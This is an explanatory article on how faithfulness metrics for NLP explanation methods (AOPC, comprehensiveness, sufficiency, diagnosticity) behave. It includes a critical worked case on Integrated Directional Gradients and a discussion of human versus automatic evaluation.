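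A narrow beam can miss the best order. In the model with "or", deleting any single feature changes nothing, so all features tie for the first deletion in a search with $B = 1$. If the search starts with $x_3$, it deletes $x_4$ next because that produces an immediate drop of 0.3, and it ends with an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. When the estimated limits are wrong in this way, a normalised score can be above 1 or below 0.

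To choose $B$, Edin and colleagues double it until the limits stop changing. A beam of 5 was enough for four of their five datasets, but AG-News, a collection of news articles, needed 1,000. They suspect that, for the AG-News models, some groups of words must be removed together before the score falls, but they haven't confirmed this. With a beam of 1,000, an article of the median length, 37 words, takes roughly 1.4 million model runs.

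### How normalising changed the rankings

The main experiment covered twelve publicly available models and eight explanation methods. For each dataset, Edin and colleagues ranked the models and the explanation methods by raw scores and by normalised scores, then measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are the same and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness: models | Comprehensiveness: methods | Sufficiency: models | Sufficiency: methods |
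|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Normalising usually changed the ranking of the models more than the ranking of the methods. On AG-News, the models' comprehensiveness ranking changed almost completely. Edin and colleagues call the pattern consistent across the datasets, but for sufficiency on SNLI, only the ranking of the methods changed, and only slightly.

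Comparisons of explanation methods on a single model therefore survive this criticism largely intact. For a single text they survive completely, because subtracting one number from every method's score and dividing by another can't change their order. Averages over many texts can still change, because normalising gives each text a different weight:

| | Limits | Method A, raw | Method B, raw | Method A, normalised | Method B, normalised |
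|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 0 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Text 2 | 0 to 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Method B scores higher on the raw average because text 2 has a much wider range and dominates the result. The raw average measures how much probability the deletions removed overall, while the normalised average measures how close each explanation came to the best for its text, so neither is the single correct one. In practice the two rank methods in mostly the same order. Edin and colleagues consider normalising unnecessary for such comparisons, though they warn that they tested too few models and datasets to rule out exceptions. They do recommend it for comparing two copies of the same network trained from different random seeds.

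Large differences between models can remain after normalising. On longer Yelp reviews, the best explanation method had a normalised comprehensiveness of 0.75 for one BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on the same film reviews. Edin and colleagues suggest that explanation methods tend to assume words act independently, an assumption the RoBERTa model may violate more than the BERT model does. Normalising can't be used to test that idea, and it does nothing about out-of-distribution inputs, since the search for the limits relies on the same altered texts as the score.

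### Raw scores in a study of pruned models

Pruning reduces the compute a language model needs by removing parts of it, and each pruned version is a new model with its own limits on the scores an explanation can reach. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, a study from June 2026, removed up to 16 attention layers, one at a time, from five language models with 32 or 36 layers each. It then measured the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of LIME and KernelSHAP explanations on up to 200 texts from each of eight datasets. Two of the researchers, Maria Maistro and Tuukka Ruotsalo, had also worked on normalised AOPC, but the study reports raw scores and their change relative to the unpruned model, neither of which accounts for the attainable limits.

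It concludes that pruning often makes explanations less faithful even when accuracy holds up. The LIME results for Llama-3 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, are the most dramatic:

| Layers removed | Accuracy | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.821 | 0.384 | 0.127 |
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.088 | 0.349 |
| 4 | 0.822 | 0.342 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0.823 | 0.336 | 0.116 |

After one layer was removed, LIME may have picked the wrong words, or the model may have changed so that no choice of words could score well. The raw numbers are consistent with both possibilities, but they do show that the metric can vary widely while accuracy stays the same.

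The researchers point out that pruned models are less confident on average, which tends to lower both measures. A probability can't fall by more than its starting value, so comprehensiveness can be at most 0.9 for a model that starts at 0.9 and 0.6 for one that starts at 0.6. On SST-2, removing 16 layers from the larger Qwen-3 model lowered comprehensiveness from 0.354 to 0.280, which counts as worse, and sufficiency from 0.367 to 0.216, which counts as better. A general loss of confidence would produce this pattern, but it doesn't explain the Llama-3 result, where sufficiency rose as comprehensiveness fell.

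Normalising takes a lot of computing power, which is a practical reason not to do it. The study had already used more than 6,000 hours of processor time. If the running time of beam search grows in proportion to model size, as Edin and colleagues say, the minute that BERT needed for 100 words becomes about an hour for a model with seven billion weights. Normalising a few dozen texts for the most surprising results would still have been feasible, and might have shown whether LIME or the limits had changed.

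### When two metrics disagree about the same model

Normalising makes scores on one metric comparable but doesn't reconcile different metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* defines two metrics as rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, some input and some pair of explanations for which they prefer opposite explanations. It proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are rank-non-equivalent with an artificial model that has four features. Converted to probabilities, the model outputs 1.00 on the intact input and behaves as follows:

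| Explanation | Output with only these features | Output without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 score better on sufficiency, where lower is better, while features 3 and 4 score better on comprehensiveness, where higher is better. Both measurements are correct. Features 2 and 3 support the output slightly better on their own, but the output depends more on features 3 and 4.

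A third explanation gives the four features scores of 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Each score equals the drop in output when only that feature is missing, so the explanation gets a perfect score on a metric that checks whether feature scores predict these drops. But its top two features have the worst sufficiency (0.95) and comprehensiveness (0.70) of the three explanations.

A single contrived case is enough to satisfy the definition, so satisfying it doesn't show how often metrics disagree in practice. Metrics can also disagree on real models, as with the film-review sentence for which one metric ranked LIME first and another ranked it last.

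According to *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, metrics can disagree because a list of highlighted words can be interpreted in several ways. It could mean that the prediction depends on these words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that these words are enough to support the prediction, which sufficiency tests. A list with scores could also be a forecast of how the output will change when particular words change. On this view, researchers should choose the metric that matches what people will use the explanation for, rather than look for one correct metric.

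The paper applies this view to the letters in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. A SHAP-type method splits the 4 points equally, 2 for each of the first two factors, so a letter with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the recent applications. Correcting either omitted factor would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. This division of the score is defensible, but if the record of credit use contains an error, the letter gives the applicant no reason to check it.

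This account explains the disagreement between comprehensiveness and sufficiency well. It is less helpful when two tests measure the same property but remove words differently, because a reversal there may be measurement error, which the paper does not rule out. Researchers could also use the account as an excuse to pick a metric after seeing the results. The paper requires them to justify their choice by how the explanation will be used, which offers some protection if they do so in advance.

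### Diagnosticity

Even among metrics that test the same claim, some may be better than others at telling good explanations from bad ones. Chan and colleagues call this ability diagnosticity. For a metric $F$ and two explanations $u$ and $v$ of the same prediction, it is

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

or the probability that the metric prefers $u$ when $u$ really is more faithful.

Estimating this seems to require the answer key that researchers don't have. Chan and colleagues get around the problem with pairs in which one explanation is very probably better. They pick a text at random, explain its label with LIME, word omission, plain gradients or Integrated Gradients, and pair the result with random scores between 0 and 1. Diagnosticity is then the share of pairs in which the metric prefers the real explanation. They collected 8,000 pairs for each combination of three datasets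 and two networks, BERT and a simpler convolutional network (CNN). These are the averages over the datasets:

| Metric | BERT | CNN | Model runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 75.5% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 75.1% | 5 |
| Monotonicity | 73.3% | 74.9% | 87 |
| Correlation | 66.9% | 71.0% | 87 |
| Switching point | 67.6% | 64.0% | 39 |
| Label change after deleting the top token | 8.1% | 10.5% | 1 |

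Monotonicity adds words back to the text from least to most important and checks whether the label's probability rises along with the importance scores. The correlation metric compares each word's importance score with the effect of deleting that word alone. The very low figures in the last row come mostly from ties, because deleting one token rarely changes the label for either explanation.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they combine high diagnosticity with few model runs. Still, in about a quarter of the pairs, the real explanation did not score better than random numbers on comprehensiveness. A metric with that error rate can be informative when averaged over thousands of texts, but it is unreliable for evaluating any single explanation.

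The estimate also assumes that a random explanation is rarely better than the method's own, which the experiment can't test. Chan and colleagues prove that if the probability of this happening is below some small $\varepsilon$, the error in diagnosticity is also below $\varepsilon$. Nobody has measured $\varepsilon$, and it may not be small for every method on every network. The details of the calculation also matter. Zhao and Aletras got a much lower figure in a similar check using a version of comprehensiveness that allowed more ties.

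### Searching for the explanation with the best score

Deletion metrics are computed from only the model, the text and the explanation, so anyone with access to the model can search for the explanation that scores best. In an accuracy test, by contrast, the correct answers can't be looked up because the testers keep the labels hidden. Zhou and Shah (2022) call this property of deletion metrics solvability in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, and their beam search later inspired the one used in normalised AOPC.

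For some metrics no search is necessary. Word omission automatically gets the best possible score on the test that deletes only the top word. For comprehensiveness and sufficiency, Zhou and Shah searched for the word order with the largest difference between the two. They explained a RoBERTa model's labels for film-review sentences:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
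| Random scores | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Plain gradients | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

The search kept 100 partial orders at each step and took 4.4 seconds per sentence, slightly less time than LIME. With a single partial order, it took 0.4 seconds and still beat LIME on both measures.

Zhou and Shah don't regard this as a defect. They argue that if comprehensiveness and sufficiency really measure the quality of an explanation, researchers should search directly for the explanations that score best, rather than invent a method on other grounds and hope it scores well.

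The usual objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The search might exploit quirks of the formula, or find deletions that disturb the model without revealing anything about how it normally works. Zhou and Shah tested for both. On the switching point, which the search did not optimize, its explanations changed the label after 25.2% of the words were deleted, compared with 28.1% for LIME. When they shuffled the rankings slightly at random, the search's scores fell somewhat faster than those of other methods but generally remained competitive.

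These checks are only partly independent, because the switching point also involves deleting words from the same model's input. Hase and colleagues' random search gives more reason for concern, because its unusually good scores disappeared once BERT was trained on incomplete texts.

The most informative check in "The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics" uses planted cues, because the search can't look up where they are. Zhou and Shah gave the reviews random labels, added or changed words to match those labels, and trained new models on the result. They then counted what share of the cue words each explanation put at the top:

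| Planted cue | Plain gradients | LIME | SHAP | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word, both labels | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| One sentence, both labels | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| One sentence, one label only | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Replaced words, both labels | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Beam search was competitive but not consistently best. For sentences planted under both labels, it did slightly worse than plain gradients, even though its comprehensiveness in the earlier test was more than twice as high. Zhou and Shah attribute this to a mismatch between what the metric computes and some kinds of cue. A method can therefore score much higher on the metric without giving a better account of what the model uses.

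Whether solvability is a flaw depends on what the score is for. Someone who wants to know which words to delete to change a model's output should use the search, which solves exactly that problem. But a high score is weaker evidence that an explanation is faithful in a broader sense when the method was built to obtain that score. Zhou and Shah add that any explanation method can also serve as a metric, by scoring other explanations on how closely they match its own. Each method would then score best on its own metric, so a top score supports an explanation method only if there is a reason to trust the metric.

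### What one favourable score is worth

Suppose the developer of a new explanation method reports an AOPC of 0.41 and notes that an earlier paper reported 0.35 for LIME on a different model. Those two numbers alone give no reason to prefer the new method. A more useful report would add three others for the same model, texts and deletion procedure:

| Deletion order | AOPC |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 |
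| LIME | 0.40 |
| New method | 0.41 |
| Best order found by beam search | 0.44 |

These invented figures would show that the new method is far better than chance and close to the highest possible score, but hardly better than LIME. If random deletion had scored 0.38 instead, the same 0.41 would suggest that deleting almost any words changes the model's prediction. The developer should also report the difference between the two methods for each text, since a few texts with a wide range of possible scores could account for an average lead of 0.01.

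Readers also cannot tell from a single score how many others the developer tried. Six metrics and two ways of removing words allow 12 comparisons with LIME. If the new method and LIME were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the new method would have a more than 99.9% chance of winning at least one. Real comparisons overlap, so the chance is lower. Developers can avoid the problem by choosing the metric before running the experiment.

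That choice should depend on what readers are supposed to learn from the explanation. A method meant to show which words a decision depends on needs good comprehensiveness, but poor sufficiency isn't necessarily a failure. If the method works by deleting words and measuring how the model's score changes, a high AOPC mainly confirms that it did so efficiently. Planted cues provide a more independent test, but only for the kinds of cue that researchers know how to plant.

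## A worked case: Integrated Directional Gradients

Integrated Directional Gradients (IDG) is a feature group attribution method, so it scores phrases as well as single words. Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese (2021) introduced it in *Integrated Directional Gradients*, where they did not report AOPC or ask people to judge its explanations. They had doubts about both kinds of test and instead compared IDG with other methods by the axioms each one satisfies. The method is still in use, and *H-Sets* (2026) contains a version for image classifiers.

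### How IDG scores a phrase

IDG starts from a parse tree, which divides a sentence into nested phrases according to its grammar. The smallest units are the individual numbers in the tokens' embeddings, of which XLNet, the language model in the example below, has 768 per token. Every number, token, word and phrase is a group that receives a score:

1. As in Integrated Gradients, choose a baseline input, such as embeddings filled with zeros, and draw a straight line from it to the real input.
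2. At many points along the line, measure how steeply the model's output changes in the direction of each group, and average the results.
3. Drop the minus signs and divide each group's result by the total for all groups. This gives the group's "dividend".
4. Score each group by adding its own dividend to the dividends of all the groups inside it.

For a model $f$, an input $x$, a baseline $b$ and a group $S$ from the family of groups $M$, the formulas are

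$$\text{IDG}(S) = \int_0^1 \nabla f(b + \alpha(x-b)) \cdot \hat{z}_S \, d\alpha$$

$$d(S) = \frac{|\text{IDG}(S)|}{\sum_{T \in M} |\text{IDG}(T)|}, \qquad v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S,\; T \in M} d(T)$$

Here $\hat{z}_S$ is the unit vector that points from the baseline to the input and is nonzero only in the coordinates in $S$. The dividend is $d(S)$ and the final score is $v(S)$. The sign of $\text{IDG}(S)$ only sets the group's colour in a diagram, which shows whether the group supports or opposes the label.

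Sikdar and colleagues' main example is "Frenetic but not really funny.", which XLNet labelled negative. The single words score 0.269 for "Frenetic", 0.137 for "but", 0.165 for "not", 0.099 for "really" and 0.189 for "funny". The full stop scores 0.138. The phrases score as follows:

| Phrase | Score | Sum of its parts' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Frenetic but | 0.407 | 0.406 |
| really funny | 0.289 | 0.288 |
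| not really funny | 0.454 | 0.454 |
| Frenetic but not really funny | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| The whole text, with the full stop | 1.000 | 0.999 |

A phrase's own dividend is supposed to measure how its words interact, but in this example it adds at most about 0.001, which could be rounding. Each phrase's score is therefore almost exactly the sum of its word scores. The sentence's eight tokens have 6,144 embedding numbers, each with its own dividend, so very little of the total is left for the phrases.

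### Why Sikdar and colleagues did not use AOPC

They begin with the problem that Sundararajan and colleagues raised, that a strange explanation may be the fault of the data, the model or the explanation method. They then give a reason for avoiding each kind of test:

- Deletion metrics such as AOPC generally measure the model's performance on out-of-distribution inputs, and Sikdar and colleagues consider the output on such inputs questionable.
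- Other tests change the model, either by adding noise to its weights or by retraining it, as in ROAR. If two explanation methods then give different explanations for the different models, it is unclear whether the models or the methods are responsible.
- For human evaluation they say only that "similar issues exist for human judgement experiments as well".

They do not elaborate on the last point, but presumably mean that when people find an explanation odd, the cause may be an odd model rather than a bad explanation method.

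The paper also offers examples in addition to the axioms. They come from a search for negations in three collections of reviews, and are shown as diagrams of the phrase scores. For the review "Nice atmosphere. Cheeseburger was not all that.", the diagram marks the first sentence as positive and the whole review as negative. The paper concludes that IDG captured the interaction correctly.

This is also human judgement, made by the researchers. The scores match how a person would read the review, which makes them plausible but not necessarily faithful. Examples the researchers chose are weaker evidence than an experiment in which other people judge a random sample. Planted cues would have avoided much of this difficulty.

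### What the axioms establish

IDG has eight axioms. Four come from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups of players create value together:

- No score is negative.
- The empty group scores zero.
- A group scores at least as much as any group inside it.
- Two separate groups score at least as much together as the sum of their individual scores.

The other four adapt the axioms of Sundararajan and colleagues. A feature that affects the output must get a positive score, and one with no effect must get zero and add nothing to any group. Interchangeable features must get equal credit, and two networks with identical outputs must get identical explanations.

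Sikdar and colleagues compared IDG with five other methods on eleven properties, including the four game-theory axioms. They credit IDG with ten and none of the others with more than five. But IDG satisfies the four axioms because it adds up dividends that are never negative. Random non-negative dividends would satisfy them too, so satisfying them is not evidence that the scores reflect what the model relied on.

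The same applies to the completeness axiom, which for Integrated Gradients means that the scores add up to the change in the model's output. IDG's scores always add up to 1 because the method divides by the total, and Sikdar and colleagues acknowledge that it satisfies completeness "trivially". The scores for one of their example film reviews add up to 1.000, although the classifier gave its label a probability of only 0.56.

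A more serious problem is that IDG can give identical scores to a model that combines two features and a model that treats them separately. Take $f_1 = x_1x_2$ and $f_2 = 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, with a baseline of zero and an input of 1 for both features. The first model outputs 1 only if both features are present, while in the second each feature contributes 0.5 regardless of the other. Along the line from the baseline, both models have an average gradient of 0.5 for each feature, so IDG gives them the same dividends:

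| Model | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | The pair's own dividend |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2$ | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |
| $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.293 | 0.293 | 0.414 |

This happens because a group's result in step 2 is just the sum of its Integrated Gradients scores divided by the length of the arrow from the baseline:

$$\text{IDG}(S) = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} \text{IG}_i}{\lVert x_S - b_S \rVert}$$

The gradient of one word can depend on the other words in the text, so interactions influence the Integrated Gradients scores. But the phrase's dividend adds no new information about those interactions.

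IDG also violates its own axiom that adding an irrelevant feature should not change a score. Suppose a model's output is $x_1$, so $x_2$ has no effect. With the same input and baseline, $x_1$ scores 0.586, but the pair scores 1. The published proof omits the pair's own dividend. The error is probably negligible for real text, but only because phrase dividends are so small that interactions barely affect the scores either.

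A method may not be useful even if it satisfies its axioms. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods satisfying both completeness and linearity, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing at inferring a model's behaviour. Linearity requires that if a model is the sum of two others, its explanation is the sum of theirs. The proof does not cover IDG, which gives up linearity to normalise its scores. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining what the explanation is for. Running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen for that purpose can then work better than a complex attribution method.

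### Whether IDG itself avoids unfamiliar inputs

Sikdar and colleagues credit only IDG with "in-distribution evaluations", another of the eleven properties. The other methods replace missing words with zeros or padding tokens, while IDG never removes only some of the words. But the line along which it integrates gradients starts at a baseline that contains no words and passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any word. With 50 steps, IDG evaluates the model at 51 points, only one of which is the real text.

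Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, criticised Integrated Gradients for this, arguing that gradients at such points may be misleading because a language model learns from the embeddings of actual words. Their criticism applies equally to IDG, which follows the same straight line.

To measure the problem, they calculated how far each intermediate point is from the nearest word in the vocabulary. For a word $w$ with intermediate points $w^1, \dots, w^m$ and a vocabulary $V$, the word-approximation error is

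$$\text{WAE}_w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \min_{u \in V} \text{dist}(w^k, u)$$

Their own method, Discretized Integrated Gradients (DIG), bends the path to stay closer to real words. It picks a neighbouring word, adjusts its embedding so that no number moves away from the baseline, and repeats this from the new word. These are the errors on film-review sentences for the version of DIG with the lower error:

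| Model | Straight line | DIG |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.344 | 0.227 |
| RoBERTa | 0.669 | 0.439 |
| BERT | 0.302 | 0.173 |

A large distance does not prove that the gradients are misleading. DIG usually scored better than Integrated Gradients on log-odds, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but the correlation between word-approximation error and log-odds averaged only 0.32 over nine combinations of model and dataset. It ranged from −0.68 to 1.00, and most of the correlations seem to be based on three methods. All three metrics involve altered text, so rejecting AOPC for that reason would mean rejecting this evidence too. But the distances don't depend on deleting words, and they contradict the claim that IDG evaluates only familiar inputs.

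DIG's curved paths can produce sentences that mean something different from the original, as Enguehard (2023) pointed out in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*. He proposed using the mask token as the baseline because language models are trained to treat it as a missing word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, suggested another curved path, again to keep the intermediate points close to real words.

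### HEDGE's AOPC and cohesion scores

Chen and colleagues reported AOPC for HEDGE, their hierarchical method, even though it also scores phrases. HEDGE repeatedly splits a text where the interaction between neighbouring parts is weakest, until only single words remain. It scores each part by running the model on that part alone and subtracting the strongest competing label's probability from the predicted label's.

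The AOPC evaluation of HEDGE used only the single words at the bottom of its hierarchy. With BERT on film-review sentences, HEDGE scored 0.479, compared with 0.464 for word omission. On full-length reviews, it scored 0.411, compared with 0.355 for the best rival. These results support HEDGE's formula for scoring words but provide little evidence about its phrases. IDG also scores every word, so Sikdar and colleagues could have computed its AOPC in the same way. Their objection is therefore about how to interpret the number.

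Chen and colleagues tested phrases with a separate measure, the cohesion score. They moved the words of the top-ranked phrase to random positions in the text and measured how far the label's probability fell, averaged over 100 rearrangements per text. With an LSTM, HEDGE scored 0.020 on sentences and 0.050 on full reviews, slightly above the 0.015 and 0.038 of ACD, an earlier hierarchical method. With BERT, HEDGE scored 0.124 on sentences and 0.103 on full reviews.

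Unlike AOPC, the cohesion score keeps every word and tests whether word order matters. But scattering the words of almost any phrase damages a sentence's grammar, especially if the phrase is long. The published comparison includes no random phrases of the same length, so it is unclear how much of the score comes from breaking up an important phrase.

Chen and colleagues also asked nine crowd workers to guess the LSTM's labels for 100 film reviews from the top-ranked words or phrases, limited to five words. The guesses matched the model's labels 89% of the time for HEDGE, 85% for LIME and 56% for KernelSHAP. Their evaluation used deletion, rearrangement and human judgement, while Sikdar and colleagues used none of these.

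### Adapting comprehensiveness and sufficiency to phrases

In a master's thesis at the University of Barcelona, *Explaining Word Interactions Using Integrated Directional Gradients*, Ballestero Ribó (2025) did test IDG with deletion metrics. For single words, he rescaled the scores to add up to 1 (ignoring minus signs). At thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1, he measured comprehensiveness by replacing every word that scored at least $t$ with padding tokens, and sufficiency by replacing all the other words. He then calculated the area under each curve, subtracting the sufficiency area from 1 so that higher is better for both measures.

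To apply this to phrases, he first extended the shorter branches of each parse tree so that all branches had the same depth. Each level of the tree then divides the whole text into words or phrases. He computed both curves at every level and averaged them over the texts. If $f_l(t)$ is the average curve at level $l$, the combined curve is

$$F(t) = \frac{\sum_l \omega_l f_l(t)}{\sum_l \omega_l}, \qquad \omega_l = \frac{\text{number of texts that reach level } l}{\text{average share of the text in the longest phrase at level } l}$$

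The weights correct for two biases. Only long texts have many levels, so the highest levels have few examples. Phrases near the top also contain much of the text, so removing them has a large effect whether or not the explanation is good. For example, a level that 1,000 texts reach, with longest phrases averaging 10% of the text, gets a weight of 10,000. A level that 300 texts reach, with longest phrases averaging 60%, gets a weight of 500.

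### The hate-speech experiment

Ballestero Ribó trained BERT to separate hateful posts from normal ones in HateXplain, a collection of posts from Twitter and Gab. The model classified 90.3% of the 1,376 test posts correctly, and he explained its predictions with IDG, Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Human annotators had marked the words that made a post hateful, so he could also measure plausibility. He used the area under the precision-recall curve, which is highest when an explanation ranks all the marked words above the others.

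| Method | Plausibility | Comprehensiveness area | Sufficiency (1 − area) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDG, words | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.68 |
| Integrated Gradients, words | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| SHAP, words | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| IDG, phrases | – | 0.13 | 0.72 |

For single words, IDG was the most plausible method but the least faithful on both measures. If the researchers had only asked people which explanations looked right, IDG would probably have ranked first despite doing worst on the deletion tests. The gaps between methods are small, though, and the thesis gives no scores for random explanations for comparison.

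The thresholds may also have put IDG at a disadvantage because, unlike AOPC, they make the test depend on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose deleting "dull" from a five-word sentence lowers the label's probability by 0.35, and deleting all five words lowers it by 0.45. One explanation gives "dull" a score of 0.90 and each other word 0.025. Another gives "dull" 0.28 and each other word 0.18. Both rank the words the same way, but the first has a comprehensiveness area of about 0.32 and the second about 0.12. IDG tends to spread its scores out. In "Frenetic but not really funny", no word scores above 0.27, so no word would count as important for almost three quarters of the thresholds.

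Ballestero Ribó concludes from the phrase results that IDG's phrase scores reflect the model's behaviour better than its word scores do. However, dividing a text into fewer parts gives each part a larger share of the total score, so each part passes more thresholds. At the top of the tree, the whole text is a single phrase with a score of 1, so it passes every threshold. Keeping that phrase leaves the text intact, so its sufficiency is perfect for any explanation method. The weights reduce this advantage but do not remove it, so the rise in comprehensiveness from 0.08 to 0.13 may come partly from the test itself.

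He did not score phrases with any other method. A useful comparison would be to sum the SHAP scores of the words in each phrase and run the same test. IDG's phrase scores can be almost exactly the sum of its word scores, so this would show whether IDG identifies important phrases any better than a method that scores only words.

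## The argument for asking people instead, and the objection to it

When a deletion metric doesn't suit a new explanation method, its developers can ask people to judge the explanations. They rarely spell out the reasoning behind this substitution, but it goes roughly like this:

1. The automatic metric is unavailable for this method, or its results are untrustworthy.
2. Explanations exist for people.
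3. People can judge from what a researcher shows them whether an explanation does its job.
4. Their judgement may therefore stand in for the metric.

The claim about metrics is often true, and hardly anyone disputes that explanations are for people. Whether the argument holds depends on the explanation's purpose. People are the right judges of an explanation meant to help them understand or decide something, but they lack the information to judge whether an explanation correctly shows what the model relied on.

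### Who makes the argument

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Saliency Explanations in NLP by Crowdsourcing*, come closest to stating the full argument for asking people. They say that machines and people process information differently, citing image classifiers that change their answer when a single pixel changes, which a person would never notice. They conclude that the interpretability of explanations "should ultimately be decided by humans". But the pixel example also supports the opposite conclusion, because if models react to things that people ignore, people are poorly placed to identify what a model reacted to.

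In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) recommend human judgement after rejecting a different metric, which some researchers had used to evaluate attention weights by how closely their word rankings agreed with those of established attribution methods. They found that the established methods often disagree with one another. On full-length film reviews, the rank correlation between LIME and Integrated Gradients was 0.654 for an LSTM but only 0.105 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. On film-review sentences, two approximations of SHAP had a correlation of 0.042 for DistilBERT, although both are meant to estimate the same quantity.

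They therefore advise practitioners to try several explanation methods and have people check which explanations match human intuition for the task. They present this check as a supplement to other metrics rather than a replacement. Their experiments undermine rank agreement but don't test AOPC.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human. They consider automatic measures most appropriate after human experiments have validated the kind of model involved, so they treat those experiments as the first step rather than a fallback. However, an explanation can be understandable and still be wrong about the model.

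### New methods evaluated by human ratings

Researchers have often used human evaluation where there was otherwise no formal evaluation, rather than as a replacement for AOPC. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (2020) reviewed 50 papers and found that 32 had either no standardised evaluation or only an informal one.

Yu, Dalvi and colleagues (2024) used human ratings in *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* because explanation methods differ too much to compare easily. Their method, LACOAT, groups words from the training data by the hidden-layer values that the model computes for them. For example, "trump" falls into different groups as a verb and as a surname. For a new text, LACOAT uses Integrated Gradients to find the most important tokens and presents the matching groups as the explanation. ChatGPT then summarises what the text and the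 group have in common.

Yu and colleagues wanted to compare this method with plain Integrated Gradients and with Cockatiel, another concept-based method. They used human evaluation, citing differences in the granularity and type of the explanations. The same differences make AOPC hard to apply fairly. Four evaluators scored each explanation from 1 to 3 for usefulness, giving 400 annotations.

*WT5?!* (2020) introduced a language model that writes an explanation along with its label, and called human judgement the most reliable way to determine whether an explanation supports a prediction. For 100 examples from each dataset, five crowd workers saw the input, the predicted label and the explanation, and decided by majority vote whether the explanation supported the label. This supplemented BLEU and F1, which the paper considered too loose and which also rely on a human standard, since they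 compare the model's explanations with human-provided ones. When the explanation consisted of highlighted passages, workers saw only one passage at a time, so they could reject a bad passage but couldn't notice a missing one.

Other researchers with the same problem used only automatic measures. *Explaining Interactions Between Text Spans* (2023) uses unranked pairs of spans as explanations. It adapts AOPC to them because, without a ranking, there are no top few pairs to test. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* divides a phrase's score equally among its words. *Beyond Attribution* (2024) chooses the metric to suit the form of the explanation. It uses AOPC where deletion makes sense. For rule-based methods such as Anchors, it reports how many inputs the rule covers and how often the model's label agrees with the rule. To compare explanations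 of different forms, it treats each one as a small model and measures how often its answers match the classifier's on altered inputs.

Researchers therefore don't have to use human ratings when they lack an AOPC score. Distrusting AOPC isn't a sufficient reason to use them either, because ratings also need evidence that they measure the right thing. Yu and colleagues tested faithfulness without relying on ratings. They altered the hidden layers to see whether the most important concept affected the prediction, which changed up to 46% of the time.

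### Jacovi and Goldberg's rule

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. People can't see what the model relied on, so they can only compare the explanation with reasons they would find convincing, which measures plausibility.

Suppose a sentiment model labels "Marlow has made another dull thriller" negative because of the director's name alone. If crowd workers are asked the question from *WT5?!*, whether the explanation supports the label, they will say that "dull" supports "negative" and that "Marlow" doesn't. Both answers are sensible, but they favour the unfaithful explanation, because the workers are judging whether a word fits a label without seeing how the model got from one to the other.

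A worker could find out whether the name affects the label by changing the name and checking whether the label flips, but the evidence would then be the model's response to the edit, which a computer can record without asking for the worker's opinion. Similarly, a developer who knows every weight in a logistic regression model could check an explanation against those weights, and so could a computer. People can judge faithfulness when they already have such evidence, but their judgement adds nothing to it.

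People's disapproval of an explanation is just as hard to interpret. According to *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), word scores should reflect the model's reasoning even when that reasoning makes no sense, so an odd-looking explanation may be faithful.

### Gold labels and user performance

Jacovi and Goldberg have a separate rule against using gold labels, the correct answers that people assign to texts. An explanation method should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes. A test that relies on correct answers brings in human expectations about what the model should do.

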